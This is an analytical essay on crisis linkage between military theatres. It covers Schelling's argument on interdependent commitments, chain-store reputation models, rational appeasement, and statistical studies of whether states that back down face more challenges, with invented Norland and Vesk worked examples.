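# Crisis linkage and credibility spillover between theatres in great-power rivalry

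## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

Crisis linkage is the idea that what a state does in one international crisis changes what other states do in a separate one. In the best-known version, if a great power backs down in one region, its rivals elsewhere will expect it to back down again, and one of them will attack. American presidents have used this argument to justify military action for more than seventy years, and political scientists still disagree about how much of it is true.

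President Truman (1950) made the classic statement of this claim after North Korea invaded South Korea in June of that year, when American troops were already fighting there. In *Radio and Television Report to the American People*, he warned that letting the invasion succeed would be "an open invitation to new acts of aggression elsewhere". His evidence was the 1930s, when, as he read the history, appeasing dictators had led to world war. Bill Clinton reasoned the same way in October 1993, after eighteen American soldiers died in Somalia. He sent more troops and said that aggressors everywhere would otherwise learn that killing Americans changes American policy. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026) recounts that speech and quotes a similar claim by Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser to Donald Trump, who said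 of the 2026 attack on Iran that nobody would now doubt that the United States acts when it says it will.

Presidents mostly assert the connection between theatres. The economist Thomas Schelling tried to explain it in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Nobody doubts that the United States would defend California, he wrote, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that it would defend France. Others readily believe that a state will defend its own territory, but it has to persuade them that it will fight for somebody else's, because they can see that it might prefer to stay out. Schelling argued that threats of this second kind make each other credible. Washington in effect told Moscow that it had to react in one place because Moscow would otherwise not believe that it would react in another. In his account, the United States stayed committed to Berlin to keep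 Soviet leaders believing its other promises, which mattered far more to him than what Europeans or Latin Americans might think.

To press the point, he imagined the United States letting the Soviet Union have California. It could not then persuade anyone that Oregon or Florida was off limits. If it fought when Soviet troops tried to take Texas, the Soviets could fairly complain of a broken promise, because the United States had all but told them they could have Texas when it gave up California.

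In its strongest form, the claim treats all commitments as interdependent, whoever the opponent and whatever the issue. Schelling did not go that far. For Pakistan to acquire some of California's status, he argued, Soviet leaders would have to lose respect for American promises elsewhere if the United States failed Pakistan. American leaders would have to know this and so feel bound to help, and Soviet leaders would have to know that the Americans felt bound. The link exists only if both sides expect it, and neither fully controls the other's expectations. He doubted that any number of treaties would make the American commitment to Pakistan as credible as the commitment to Britain naturally was. He also thought that American inaction over the Berlin Wall had done the United States some harm, but would have done less if nobody had ever expected it to act. So there is no single answer to whether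 commitments are interdependent, since a rival may connect two of them and ignore a third.

### Resolve, credibility and two kinds of deterrence

A theatre is a region that military planners treat as a separate arena, such as Europe or the western Pacific. Resolve is how far a state will risk war to get what it wants on a given issue. It can differ between issues, so a government willing to lose an army defending its capital may not risk a ship for a distant reef.

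Credibility is observers' belief that a state will carry out a particular threat or promise. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) gives the usual measure, which is the probability that observers assign to the threat being real. Credibility depends on capability as well as resolve, so a landlocked state that threatens a naval blockade has none, however determined it is.

Reputation for resolve is narrower than credibility because it covers only what others believe about a state's resolve based on its past behaviour. A government that has given way in three fishing disputes enters the fourth with a reputation for giving way. But a state can be credible without any relevant record. California is again an example, since others don't need to have seen the United States fight for it to believe that it would.

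Deterrence comes in two forms, and mixing them causes much of the confusion in this field. General deterrence discourages challenges before any crisis has begun. It was working on every day of the Cold War when nobody in Moscow proposed seizing West Berlin because the likely consequences were too severe. Immediate deterrence discourages an attack that somebody is already threatening. A firm American warning to Iraq in July 1990, when Iraqi troops were massing on the Kuwaiti border, would have been an attempt at immediate deterrence. Fearon suggests that the war that followed arguably resulted from the lack of such a warning.

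Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) point out that general deterrence has already failed once a crisis erupts. The challenger considered the defender's visible strengths and weaknesses beforehand and went ahead anyway. So if a retreat in one region does encourage attacks in another, much of the effect should show up in decisions to start a crisis, and a study that looks only at behaviour inside crises may miss it.

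### Three channels

Public debate runs together three quite different ways in which one crisis can affect another.

Credibility spillover is a change in how far others believe a state in one theatre, or on one issue, because of what it did in another. Truman and Schelling had this in mind. Most people assume that fighting raises a state's credibility elsewhere and retreating lowers it, but Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes this. His work combines survey experiments in the United States and Britain with statistics and historical cases. According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's summary of it, fighting can produce a backlash at home that leaves a state less willing to fight next time, and rivals notice. He expects this mainly when the war aims at regime change, few direct security interests are at stake, the costs are high, or the state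 loses. Sceptics hold that conflicts differ so much that observers can learn little about a state's conduct in one from its conduct in another.

Diversion of force is simpler. Ships, troops, munitions or attention that a state uses in one theatre are unavailable in another, and a rival can exploit the gap without forming any opinion about the defender's character. Truman's policy in 1950 reflected this worry. In his *Radio and Television Address to the American People* on 19 July, Truman (1950) said that the United States needed forces "over and above what is needed in Korea", and asked Congress for about $10 billion. By September he was planning to expand the armed forces from about one and a half million people to nearly three million. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that he also told Congress in July that he had ordered faster military aid to Indochina,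 because aggression might come outside Korea. Although fighting in Korea was meant to discourage attacks elsewhere, he still wanted troops to meet them.

Bargaining linkage is a deliberate trade or threat that ties a concession on one issue to conduct on another. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its volume on Richard Nixon's foreign policy ideas, *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*, lists linkage as one of the three main themes. The volume includes the February 1969 letter in which Nixon explained linkage to his defence secretary. The Soviet Union wanted talks on strategic weapons, while Nixon wanted help with the Middle East and Vietnam. He proposed that the timing of the arms talks should depend partly on progress there, and that the United States should keep open, at least in public, the option of holding no talks. Yet two weeks later he assured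 congressional leaders that progress on one front was not "a condition" of progress on the other, and a partial denial like this makes a bargain hard to trace afterwards.

Linkage can also change beliefs, so the channels are not fully separate. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) models two states bargaining over two issues at once. When two issues are at stake, but not when only one is, statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker can sharply change the other side's beliefs about the speaker's resolve. A state can sometimes even convey with certainty that it will go to war unless it gets its way on both issues.

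### An invented case

Suppose a country called Norland has ten warships and is committed to keeping a western strait open and protecting an eastern island. Its rival, Vesk, wants the island. A third country closes the strait.

If Norland gives way over the strait and credibility spillover is at work, Vesk's planners will lower their estimate of Norland's willingness to fight for the island, even if no ship has left the east. The lower estimate should outlast the crisis. If diversion is at work, the planners will track how many of Norland's ships remain in the east. Their opportunity begins when ships sail west, before anyone knows who will win at the strait, and ends when the ships return with full magazines. Victory there shortens the opportunity only by bringing the ships home sooner. Bargaining linkage requires Vesk to communicate that the two disputes are connected. It might offer to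 get the strait reopened if Norland stops arming the island, and there should be a record of the offer, or at least of a hint clear enough for Norland to understand.

Now let the effects collide. Say the island is worth 100 to Vesk and a war over it costs Vesk 120, win or lose. Let *q* be the probability, in Vesk's eyes, that Norland fights for the island, and *w* the probability that Vesk wins if it does. An attack is then worth

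(1 − *q*) × 100 + *q* × (100*w* − 120)

to Vesk, against zero for leaving the island alone.

| Situation | *q* | *w* | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis over the strait | 0.6 | 0.3 | −14 |
| Norland gives way at the strait | 0.5 | 0.3 | +5 |
| Norland fights there with eight of its ten ships | 0.7 | 0.8 | +2 |

Attacking the island is worthwhile for Vesk whether Norland gives way or fights. In the last row, Norland has proved its resolve, and Vesk thinks it more likely to defend the island than before, but Norland has only two ships left to defend it with. These numbers were chosen to produce this result, and a bigger gain in *q* or a smaller deployment would have kept the island safe. A government that says "we must fight here so that they believe us there" is claiming that the gain in credibility outweighs the loss of available forces, though it usually mentions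 only the gain.

### Two questions and a standard of proof

One question is whether a crisis in one region makes military action elsewhere more likely. The other is whether a rival's apparent setback in a dispute over artificial intelligence changes a state's incentive to speed up its own programme or escalate.

The AI question is similar. A government has to decide what it means when its rival drops a threat or loses access to advanced chips. A dropped threat is evidence about resolve, whereas losing chips reduces capability, as the absence of warships does, though possibly for much longer. Either side may also offer a concession on chips in exchange for one on another issue. The word "apparent" matters because a government acts on what it believes about its rival's position, and that belief may be wrong. A state that thinks its rival is falling behind may race harder, but it may also relax.

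For either question, the fact that one event followed another is weak evidence, because attacks follow victories and quiet years as well as retreats. A fair test compares what happened after the first crisis with what happened in similar circumstances without one. Isolating the effect of a retreat also requires cases in which the defender stood firm. The test should include retreats after which nothing happened, which are easy to overlook because historians rarely write about invasions that did not take place.

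A count that includes only crises can mislead. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett examined 58 crises in which a state threatened force to protect another country from attack, and judged that the threat worked in 34 of them. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein applied the same definition to the same cases and found that only 10 qualified, with at most two successes. Fearon attributes much of the gap to a selection effect. Challengers choose their crises according to what they already believe about the defender. If the defender looked committed from the start, only a challenger that badly wants change will go ahead, and such a challenger is hard to stop. So among crises, the most credible threats should fail most often. By excluding cases in which the threats were not very credible, Lebow and Stein raised the failure rate among those that remained. A reader of such data could conclude that credibility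 is useless, when it may have prevented many crises that never entered the data.

A good test also needs evidence of the challenger's own reasoning, preferably from private papers written at the time. People often blame the attack on South Korea on Secretary of State Dean Acheson's speech leaving the country outside the American defence perimeter. Schelling, who had every reason to favour this explanation, noted that as far as he knew no decisive evidence showed that the speech had influenced the Russians, Chinese or Koreans. Researchers disagree about what evidence would settle such a question. In the dispute that Fearon describes, Huth and Russett inferred intentions from visible behaviour such as statements and troop movements. Lebow and Stein objected that troops move for many reasons, and wanted documents read in context. Huth and Russett replied that without fixed rules, a scholar who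 already knows the outcome can find whatever intention fits it. Both objections seem right. The review article *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020) sees scholars moving towards agreement that reputation matters, but still finds little evidence on the psychology of observers, which is where spillover has to happen.

Last, a test has to rule out common causes. A state in economic decline may retreat in one region and be attacked in another because of the decline, even if the attacker learned nothing from the retreat. One opponent may also have planned both moves in advance. Truman's speeches illustrate this second problem. In July he called the invasion of Korea a warning that Communist forces might attack elsewhere, an inference about the attacker that did not depend on what the United States did next. His "open invitation" remark in September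 was a claim about how others would interpret an American failure to respond. A second attack in 1951 would have seemed to confirm both statements, although only the September one concerns credibility spillover.

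## Formal models: when a retreat in one place should matter in another

Schelling used examples such as California and Pakistan to explain why commitments might depend on each other. Economists later worked out the mathematics, mostly by studying price wars between shops. They asked whether a company with stores in many towns should drive a newcomer out of business in one town, even at a loss, to deter newcomers in the others. This reasoning resembles Truman's argument about Korea. The earliest formal analysis concluded that the company should never do this, but economists reached the opposite conclusion when they assumed that newcomers were unsure what kind of company they faced.

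### The chain-store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten published the puzzle in 1978. A chain has a store in each of twenty towns, and each town has one potential competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to open a rival store, and each can see everything that happened earlier. When one enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both.

In Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), the chain earns *a* (where *a* > 1) in a town that no competitor enters, 0 where it shares the market and −1 where it fights a price war. A competitor earns 0 if it stays out, *b* if it enters and the chain shares, and *b* − 1 if it enters and the chain fights, where *b* is between 0 and 1. So a competitor expects to gain from entering only if it thinks the probability of a price war is below *b*.

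Every competitor enters and the chain never fights, although most people's instinct is that it should fight the first few to keep the others away. The reasoning runs backwards from the last town. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* begins with competitors already in nineteen of the towns. In the twentieth, the chain has nobody left to deter, so it shares, because 0 is better than −1. The last competitor knows this and enters. A price war in the nineteenth town could be worthwhile only if it kept the last competitor out, but that competitor will enter whatever happens, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town, and so on back to the first.

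This conclusion holds even if the chain has for some reason fought every competitor so far, as Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*. The next competitor still expects the chain not to fight, because nineteen price wars have not changed what the chain will gain or lose in the twentieth town. Selten did not expect well-informed people to play this way, which is why he called it a paradox.

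Applied to foreign policy, the result means that credibility cannot spill over between theatres if every government knows exactly what each commitment is worth to the defender. Everyone could then have predicted a retreat over a distant strait from the strait's value to the defender, so a rival in another theatre learns nothing from it.

### Doubt about the defender's type

Kreps and Wilson published their solution in the same journal issue as Milgrom and Roberts. Both pairs traced the paradox to an assumption of common knowledge. In Selten's game, everybody knows that the chain loses by fighting, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on.

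Kreps and Wilson removed this certainty. In their version, competitors think there is a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it gains from a price war. A "weak" chain has Selten's payoffs but can imitate a strong one. In their example, *b* is one half and competitors initially think there is a 10% chance that the chain is strong. A competitor will enter if it thinks the chance of a price war is below one half, so entry looks like an easy decision when the chain is only 10% likely to be strong.

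Even a weak chain will fight when it has many towns left to protect. A price war costs it 1, but sharing the market would reveal that it is weak, and every later competitor would enter. Competitors therefore stay out as long as at least four towns remain. When three remain, a weak chain has less to protect and fights only a third of the time. Since there is a 10% chance that the chain is strong and certain to fight, and a 90% chance that it is weak, the total chance of a price war is 10% plus a third of 90%, or 40%. That is low enough for the competitor to enter. Everyone then learns that the chain is weak if it shares, while a fight raises the believed chance that it is strong from 10% to 25%.

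With the same *b*, an initial suspicion of one in a thousand is enough to keep competitors out while more than ten towns remain. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with a version in which every competitor knows that the chain is weak but is unsure whether the others know. The chain may still fight early on to impress the others, so each competitor still stays away.

Milgrom and Roberts introduced the doubt differently. Their chain always loses money on a price war, but competitors suspect that it may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. If competitors ruled this out, past behaviour would be irrelevant to any forecast, but even a slight suspicion makes it worthwhile for the chain to fight early, and more so the longer it expects to go on facing competitors. When the doubt is very small, price wars become extremely rare, although the threat of one still keeps competitors out. The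 number of fights may therefore be a poor measure of reputation.

Even within the model, the result has limits. A weak chain that cares little about the future gives in at once. In Kreps and Wilson's version, this happens when it values the next round's earnings at less than 1/(*a* + 1) of this round's, or a third if *a* is 2. The outcome also changes when the chain faces the same challenger repeatedly and is unsure how tough that challenger is. Both sides then have a reputation to protect, and each holds out for the other to give up first, at a loss to both. Kreps and Wilson also acknowledge that they made reputation unusually fragile, since one retreat marks the chain as weak for good. This fragility is part of what makes its reputation so valuable.

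*Reputation and Hegemonic Stability* (Alt, Calvert and Humes, 1988) applies this kind of model to a hegemon, a state powerful enough to set rules for others. Theorists of hegemonic stability hold that international cooperation depends on such a state. Some think it secures cooperation by providing benefits and others by punishing those who refuse, and the paper combines both ideas in one game. Its example is OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. Saudi Arabia can discipline other producers by letting the price fall, but the cost to itself varies unpredictably from one period to the next. On this reading, the price collapse of 1985–86 was a Saudi investment in reputation, aimed at high-cost producers outside the cartel such as Britain and Norway.

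Letting the hegemon's willingness to punish vary is an important departure from the 1982 models, in which a chain store that is strong in one town is strong in all of them. The hegemon's willingness may be high this year and low the next, or high over oil and low over fishing, so its rivals have to judge how much they can infer from one episode about another.

### How much of a retreat carries over

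The earlier example of Norland and Vesk assumed how much a retreat at the strait would lower Vesk's estimate that Norland would fight for the island. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, allows a more careful calculation. The numbers below are new, also invented, and leave out warships for now.

Call the strait theatre A and the island theatre B. Before the crisis, Vesk thinks there is a 50% chance that Norland is resolute. A resolute Norland stands firm in A 90% of the time. An irresolute one stands firm 40% of the time, because it sometimes bluffs. Norland retreats. A resolute Norland would have done that 10% of the time and an irresolute one 60% of the time, so the chance that Norland is resolute falls to

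(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

That figure describes Norland's resolve over the strait, and Vesk wants the island. Let *r* be a weight between 0 and 1 for how far theatre A informs theatre B. Then

belief in B = *r* × 14% + (1 − *r*) × 50%

One can read *r* as the chance that whatever determined Norland's resolve in A also determines it in B. If Norland's resolve in A and B is unrelated, Vesk's estimate for B remains at its initial 50%.

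Suppose Vesk gains 1 if it takes the island unopposed and loses 1.5 if Norland resists, and only a resolute Norland would resist. If *q* is the probability Vesk assigns to Norland being resolute in B, Vesk's expected payoff from attacking is (1 − *q*) − 1.5*q*, which is positive when *q* is below 40%.

| Weight *r* | Belief that Norland is resolute in B | Does Vesk attack? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | No |
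| 0.2 | 43% | No |
| 0.5 | 32% | Yes |
| 1 | 14% | Yes |

The tipping point is *r* = 0.28. Two advisers in Norland could agree about the retreat, Vesk's ambitions and every payoff, but still disagree about whether an invasion is coming because one puts *r* at 0.2 and the other at 0.5.

The value of *r* needed for an attack also depends on the starting belief. If Vesk had begun at 70%, the retreat would have lowered the belief about A to 28%, and *r* would have to exceed about 0.71 before Vesk attacked. At a starting belief of 95%, no value of *r* is high enough, and Schelling's California is a case like this.

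Much of the argument between believers in reputation and their critics is about the size of *r*. A president who says that a retreat anywhere invites attack everywhere assumes that *r* is close to 1, while a critic who thinks that rivals look only at the interests and forces involved in each dispute puts it near 0. The chain-store models can't settle this, because Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, assume that competitors suspect from the start that the chain has the same character in every town, and their results follow from that suspicion. Kreps and Wilson suspected that an analyst could get almost any result by choosing the initial doubt cleverly, and wrote that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this". The size of *r* has to come from evidence about how governments judge each other, such as statistics on past disputes, and it may vary with the pair of disputes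 and the rival.

### When conceding preserves deterrence

The calculation so far has left out Norland's ten ships, and the chain-store models have no equivalent to them. In these models, a price war costs the chain money but leaves it just as able to fight the next one. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, kept the 1982 reasoning but dropped this assumption. He defines appeasement as unilateral concessions to a challenger in the hope of avoiding or delaying a conflict.

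In his model a central state faces two challengers in turn. A challenger that submits pays the centre the stakes, *t*. If it resists, the centre can concede and get nothing, or fight, in which case each side loses *k*. A centre that fights collects *t* only if it is strong. The challengers initially assign probability π to the centre being strong.

When resources are unlimited, Treisman's model reproduces the familiar result. If the stakes are moderate, with *t* between *k* and *k*π/(1 − π), there is an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by abandoning alone) in which even a weak centre is willing to fight the earlier challenger to deter the later one. Treisman then assumes that fighting uses up resources, so a strong centre that has already fought once collects only *t*/α from another fight, where α > 1.

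Suppose, for illustration, that the stakes are 3, the cost of fighting is 2, and the believed probability that Norland is strong is 75%. Norland is in fact strong. It meets a western challenger and then Vesk.

Suppose first that Norland's forces recover fully between the two crises. Norland gains 3 − 2 = 1 by fighting in the west. Vesk can then submit and lose 3, or resist and lose 5 if Norland is strong and nothing if Norland is weak. With a 75% chance that Norland is strong, Vesk would lose 3.75 on average by resisting, so it submits. Norland gains another 3 and ends with 4, whereas it could have ended with at most 3 if it had conceded in the west. A weak Norland would also fight in the west, losing 2 there but gaining 3 from Vesk, because conceding would reveal its weakness.

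Now suppose that a repeat fight brings in only half as much (α = 2). After a war in the west, even a strong Norland would gain just 1.5 by fighting Vesk and lose 2, so it would not fight. Vesk can work this out and therefore resists, and Norland ends with the 1 it won in the west. If Norland concedes in the west instead, it meets Vesk with fresh forces. Vesk again faces an average loss of 3.75 if it resists and a certain loss of 3 if it submits, so it submits.

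| What a strong Norland does in the west | Its total if forces recover | Its total if a repeat fight yields half |
|---|---|---|
| Fights | 4 | 1 |
| Concedes | 3 at most | 3 |

Only α differs between the two columns, and that change switches the better policy in the west from fighting to conceding. Everyone is as calculating as before, and Vesk still cares about Norland's reputation.

The concession also leaves Norland's reputation unchanged. A weak Norland would have conceded in the west too, so Vesk cannot tell from the concession which kind it is facing, and its belief stays at 75%. In the calculation with *r*, this is like raising the chance that a resolute Norland retreats in A from 10% to match that of an irresolute one. The belief about B then stays at 50% whatever *r* is.

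Treisman finds that, with depletion, fighting can deter the next challenger only if *t* lies between α*k* and α*k*π/(α − π), which is impossible once α exceeds 2π. If the belief π is 75%, the limit is α = 1.5, so fighting no longer deters the next challenger when a repeat fight would win less than two-thirds of what fresh forces would have won.

Treisman did not claim that the idea was new. Machiavelli warned that a ruler who yields to a threat will face further demands, but in the next paragraph he limited the warning to rulers with a single enemy. He advised a ruler with several enemies to give up some possessions to one of them. In Thucydides' account, Pericles urged the Athenians to abandon their farmland to Sparta without a fight, because their colonies would revolt if Athens had too few troops left to send against them.

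But conceding works in the model only if challengers initially think the defender is more likely strong than weak, and only if the stakes are not too high. For some intermediate stakes, both fighting and conceding can be equilibria, and which occurs depends on what everyone expects. Treisman accepts that conceding is never rational when the challenger means to destroy the defender in one blow. He also sets aside wars that leave the victor richer and stronger. The western challenger in his model does not use its gains to become more dangerous, although that is a main worry for people who draw lessons from Munich.

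Vesk also has to understand Norland's position. Vesk does not think less of Norland for conceding because it knows that a strong Norland would have conceded too. If Vesk believes, even wrongly, that Norland had ships to spare, it will see the same concession as weakness. A government that concedes to save its forces therefore has good reason to let rivals see how stretched it is, but rivals can use the same information to decide when to attack.

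### Context, and a defender known to want a reputation

Treisman's model gives one reason for *r* to vary. How much other states learn from a concession depends on the stakes and on the losses that fighting would bring at the time. If the United States conceded to a nuclear-armed North Korea, he argues, other states would learn little about whether it would fight a country without nuclear weapons, since even a very resolute government might avoid a nuclear war. He rejects Ronald Reagan's claim that American credibility worldwide depended on defeating the Sandinistas in Nicaragua, at least if Nicaragua was a minor interest. He has more sympathy for Margaret Thatcher's fear that losing the Falklands would encourage challenges in Gibraltar and Belize, where the stakes looked similar.

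Sartori's *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (2016) comes closer to a theory of *r* itself. She models two successive disputes. The part of a defender's resolve that outsiders cannot see may persist between them or change, and the probability that it persists can take any value. When that probability is low, reputations do not form, because observers can infer too little about the later dispute from behaviour in the earlier one. This is roughly what critics of reputation have in mind.

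Her less obvious result is that reputations also fail to form when resolve is too persistent. A resolute defender can stand out only if an irresolute one accepts a poor offer in the earlier dispute and so reveals its lack of resolve. An irresolute defender that expects to remain irresolute has more to lose from revealing this, so it holds out for a better offer. If resolve is persistent enough, the challenger is unwilling to make any offer that the irresolute defender would accept. Reputation therefore matters most when resolve is moderately persistent.

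This complicates the Norland example, in which *r* is just a multiplier and Norland behaves the same way in A whatever the value of *r*. In Sartori's model, a change in how far resolve carries over also changes what the defender does in the earlier dispute, and so what anyone can learn from it. She finds a similar problem when the defender expects the next dispute to be much bigger. If American leaders fought in Korea with future crises in Europe in mind, she argues, fighting there was unlikely to earn them a reputation for resolve. Reputations form more easily when the same two states expect to meet again, because the challenger then benefits from knowing how resolute the defender is and will risk losses by testing it.

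The problem with Korea arises whenever rivals know that a defender wants to look tough. In Kreps and Wilson's game, a weak chain with many towns left to defend fights just as reliably as a strong one, so a competitor that saw an early price war would still put the chance that the chain is strong at 10%. Fighting keeps a weak chain from revealing its weakness, but it does not persuade anyone that the chain is strong.

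In the Norland example, suppose that concern for its reputation leads an irresolute Norland to stand firm in A 80% of the time instead of 40%. Standing firm then raises Vesk's belief that Norland is resolute over the strait from 50% to only 53%, instead of 69%. A retreat lowers it to 33%, instead of 14%, and Vesk would then attack the island only if *r* were above 0.6. More bluffing reduces the damage from a retreat only if resolute states sometimes retreat too. Kreps and Wilson's strong chain never does, so in their game a single retreat proves that the chain is weak, however often a weak chain bluffs. Real governments are probably more like Norland, if only because a resolute one may have to retreat when its ships are elsewhere.

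Challengers can also plan around a defender's concern for its reputation. Sechser's *Goliath's Curse* (2010) covers threats meant to make a weaker state change its behaviour. If the challenger knows how much giving in would damage the target's reputation, it can demand less or offer something in return, and even a target that cares about its reputation will then comply. Such threats still often fail, and Sechser argues that this is because the challenger's own military strength makes that information harder to get.

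## Statistics on two centuries of disputes

Much in the models depends on *r*, the weight that observers in one theatre give to a retreat in another. The obvious way to look for it is to count how often states are challenged after they back down. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo made the best-known count for the journal *International Organization* and describe it in *What American Credibility Myth?* (2016). They found that states that had given in to an opponent's demands were about twice as likely to face another challenge. This contradicted Ted Hopf, Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press, who had found little sign in the historical record that leaders judge a rival by its past retreats.

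### From a dispute to a row of data

The study starts from the standard list of militarized interstate disputes, cases in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. The list contains 2,332 disputes between 1816 and 2001. Each counts as one entry, whether it was a threat that came to nothing or the Second World War.

To include years without disputes, the study uses directed dyad-years, with one row of data for each possible challenger, target and year. Britain and France have two rows for 1890, one with each as the possible challenger. A world of 100 states has 9,900 rows a year. Each row records whether the challenger started a dispute with the target, and what the target had done in earlier disputes. In nearly all rows, the challenger started no dispute.

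Dispute counts need to record who started each dispute, because a state that has just backed down may pick fights to repair its image, and an undirected count would mistake those fights for challenges to it. In 2010, Joe Clare and Vesna Danilovic found that among long-standing rivals, states that had backed down in one crisis were more likely to start a later dispute. In *The Consequences of Defeat*, Barnhart (2021) found that states that fight and lose also start more disputes than other states, including disputes with countries that had no part in the defeat. In this form of crisis linkage, the state that suffered the setback becomes the aggressor, whereas the usual warning is that others will challenge it.

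Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's main measure counts a state as yielding only if it gave way without using force. It counts a state as victorious if it used force and got everything it wanted, as the Soviet Union did when it crushed the Prague Spring in 1968. The measure leaves out stalemates, compromises and defeats after fighting, because observers could see those as signs of either resolve or weakness. Egypt lost the 1973 war against Israel, for example, but had shown that it would fight a stronger opponent.

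This makes the measure cleaner but excludes many of the retreats American presidents talk about. The United States fought for years in Vietnam before it left, so its withdrawal does not count as yielding. Somalia does not count either, because the opponent was a militia. When the researchers added states that gave way after using force, the effect remained but was sometimes weaker.

They also assumed that memories fade. A retreat scores 1 in the following year and loses 0.1 each year until it reaches zero. As a check, they built a second score from all of a state's disputes over the past ten years:

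score = (weighted retreats − weighted victories) ÷ (weighted total of all disputes)

A dispute from *k* years ago has a weight of 1 − *k*/10. Suppose a state yielded last year, had a stalemate three years ago and won a war five years ago. Its score is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5), or about 0.19, on a scale from −1 (it always fights and wins) to 1 (it always backs down). The two measures gave similar results.

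To account for other reasons why one state might challenge another, the study controls for the two states' combined military and economic capabilities, how unequal those capabilities are, whether the states are democracies, allies or major powers, and whether they share a border or lie within 150 miles of each other by sea. It also controls for the number of disputes the target had been in during the previous ten years.

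### What happens after a retreat

| Comparison | Difference in the yearly chance of a challenge |
|---|---|
| Target yielded last year, against no yielding for ten years | More than 2.5 times as likely |
| The same, controlling for the target's past disputes | More than twice as likely |
| The same, counting only challengers to which the target had not yielded | About 60% more likely |
| New territorial challenge after yielding over territory | More than 15 times as likely |
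| New territorial challenge after yielding over something else | Much smaller, not statistically significant |
| Target has won no fight for ten years, against a victory last year | 50% more likely |

The first number is too high because some states are in disputes all the time, which gives them more chances both to yield and to be challenged. Controlling for past disputes removes some of this bias. Without that control, the effect of a victory is understated and appears to be almost zero.

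The 60% figure is the most relevant to the claim that weakness in one place invites attack by somebody else, because it excludes the opponent that won the concession and so experienced the target giving way directly. The remaining challengers could only have watched. If a lesson explains the difference, they drew a weaker one than that opponent did, but apparently not a negligible one.

The results differ even more sharply by issue. A territorial retreat is followed by far more territorial challenges, but a retreat over another issue is not clearly followed by more of them. If non-territorial retreats had no effect, chance would still produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 7% of the time (*p* = 0.067), slightly above the conventional limit of 5%. These retreats may have an effect, but it is much smaller than the effect of territorial ones. Disputes over who should govern a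 country followed roughly the same pattern as territorial disputes, while disputes over policy did not.

Replacing the leader did not erase the effect of a country's earlier retreat. The researchers found no statistical difference between retreats by leaders still in office and retreats by leaders who had left. However, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth find in a survey experiment that leaders' personal reputations matter more when the leaders are influential.

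### What 60% means for one pair of states

The 60% increase applies to a rare event, so the absolute increase is small. The study's percentages are for a pair of states with typical values on the other variables. Such a pair hardly ever has a dispute, because most pairs of states are far apart and include no major power.

For a pair of rivals, the risk would rise by a factor of less than 1.6, because they are already more likely to have a dispute. The study uses a probit model, which adds up the influences on a dispute into a score and converts the score into a probability along an S-shaped curve. The same addition to the score raises the probability by a larger percentage when a dispute is very unlikely than when it is already fairly likely. The table below applies the addition that would turn 0.1% into 0.16% to two riskier pairs. The starting risks are illustrative and do not come from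 the study.

| Pair of states | Yearly risk without a retreat | Yearly risk after a retreat | Extra disputes per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, with no quarrel | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.6 |
| Occasional friction | 2% | 2.8% | 8 |
| Active rivals | 5% | 6.6% | 16 |

For the active rivals, a retreat raises the risk by about a third, compared with 60% for the distant pair, but it adds far more disputes. Even after a retreat, the active rivals have a 93% chance of no dispute in the following year. These figures don't support a president's claim that a retreat *will* bring an attack.

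A threat or a naval display counts the same as an invasion in these calculations, although the basic result holds when the researchers look only at disputes in which people died. The researchers describe the overall effect of a retreat as about as large as the difference in risk between two democracies and a pair that includes a dictatorship.

### The study does not test region

The published article, the best-known statistical study of reputation, tests whether a reputation carries over to other observers, other issues and later leaders. It does not test whether a retreat in one region leads to challenges in another, which is the central question about theatres.

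The control for borders and short sea crossings measures how close the challenger is to the target. The theatre question is about the distance between the first dispute and the second, so the control does not test it. If Norland yields to one western neighbour and a second western neighbour then challenges it, that challenge counts towards the 60% in the same way as an attack by Vesk on the island in the east.

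Suppose uninvolved states normally challenge a target ten times over some period, five times in the region of the retreat and five times elsewhere. If a retreat raises challenges in that region to eleven and leaves those elsewhere at five, the total rises by 60%, to sixteen, with no effect across regions. An equal rise everywhere could produce the same total, and the published figure can't distinguish between the two.

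To test whether the effect of a retreat extends beyond its region, researchers would record where each retreat took place, split later challenges into those in the same region and those outside it, and estimate the effect on each. In *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) list as an open question how widely observers apply a lesson from one situation to others. They define a reputation for resolve as a reputation for not backing down "in a certain class of disputes", and treat the boundaries of that class as depending partly on whether resolve has the same causes in each dispute.

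The territorial result suggests that the effect across theatres is smaller than 60%, though this is a guess. Observers seem to care whether the new dispute resembles the old one, and disputes in different theatres usually differ in more than location. The allies, forces and stakes may differ too. Even so, a rival may find a retreat over one island more informative about a dispute over another island far away than about a trade quarrel next door.

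Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo extend their argument to theatres. The United States cannot concentrate its forces in Europe, Asia and the Middle East at the same time, so they argue that it gains especially from a reputation that prevents challenges from starting. This is a good reason to want such a reputation, but the claim that standing firm in one region earns it in the others still needs evidence.

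### Studies of great powers

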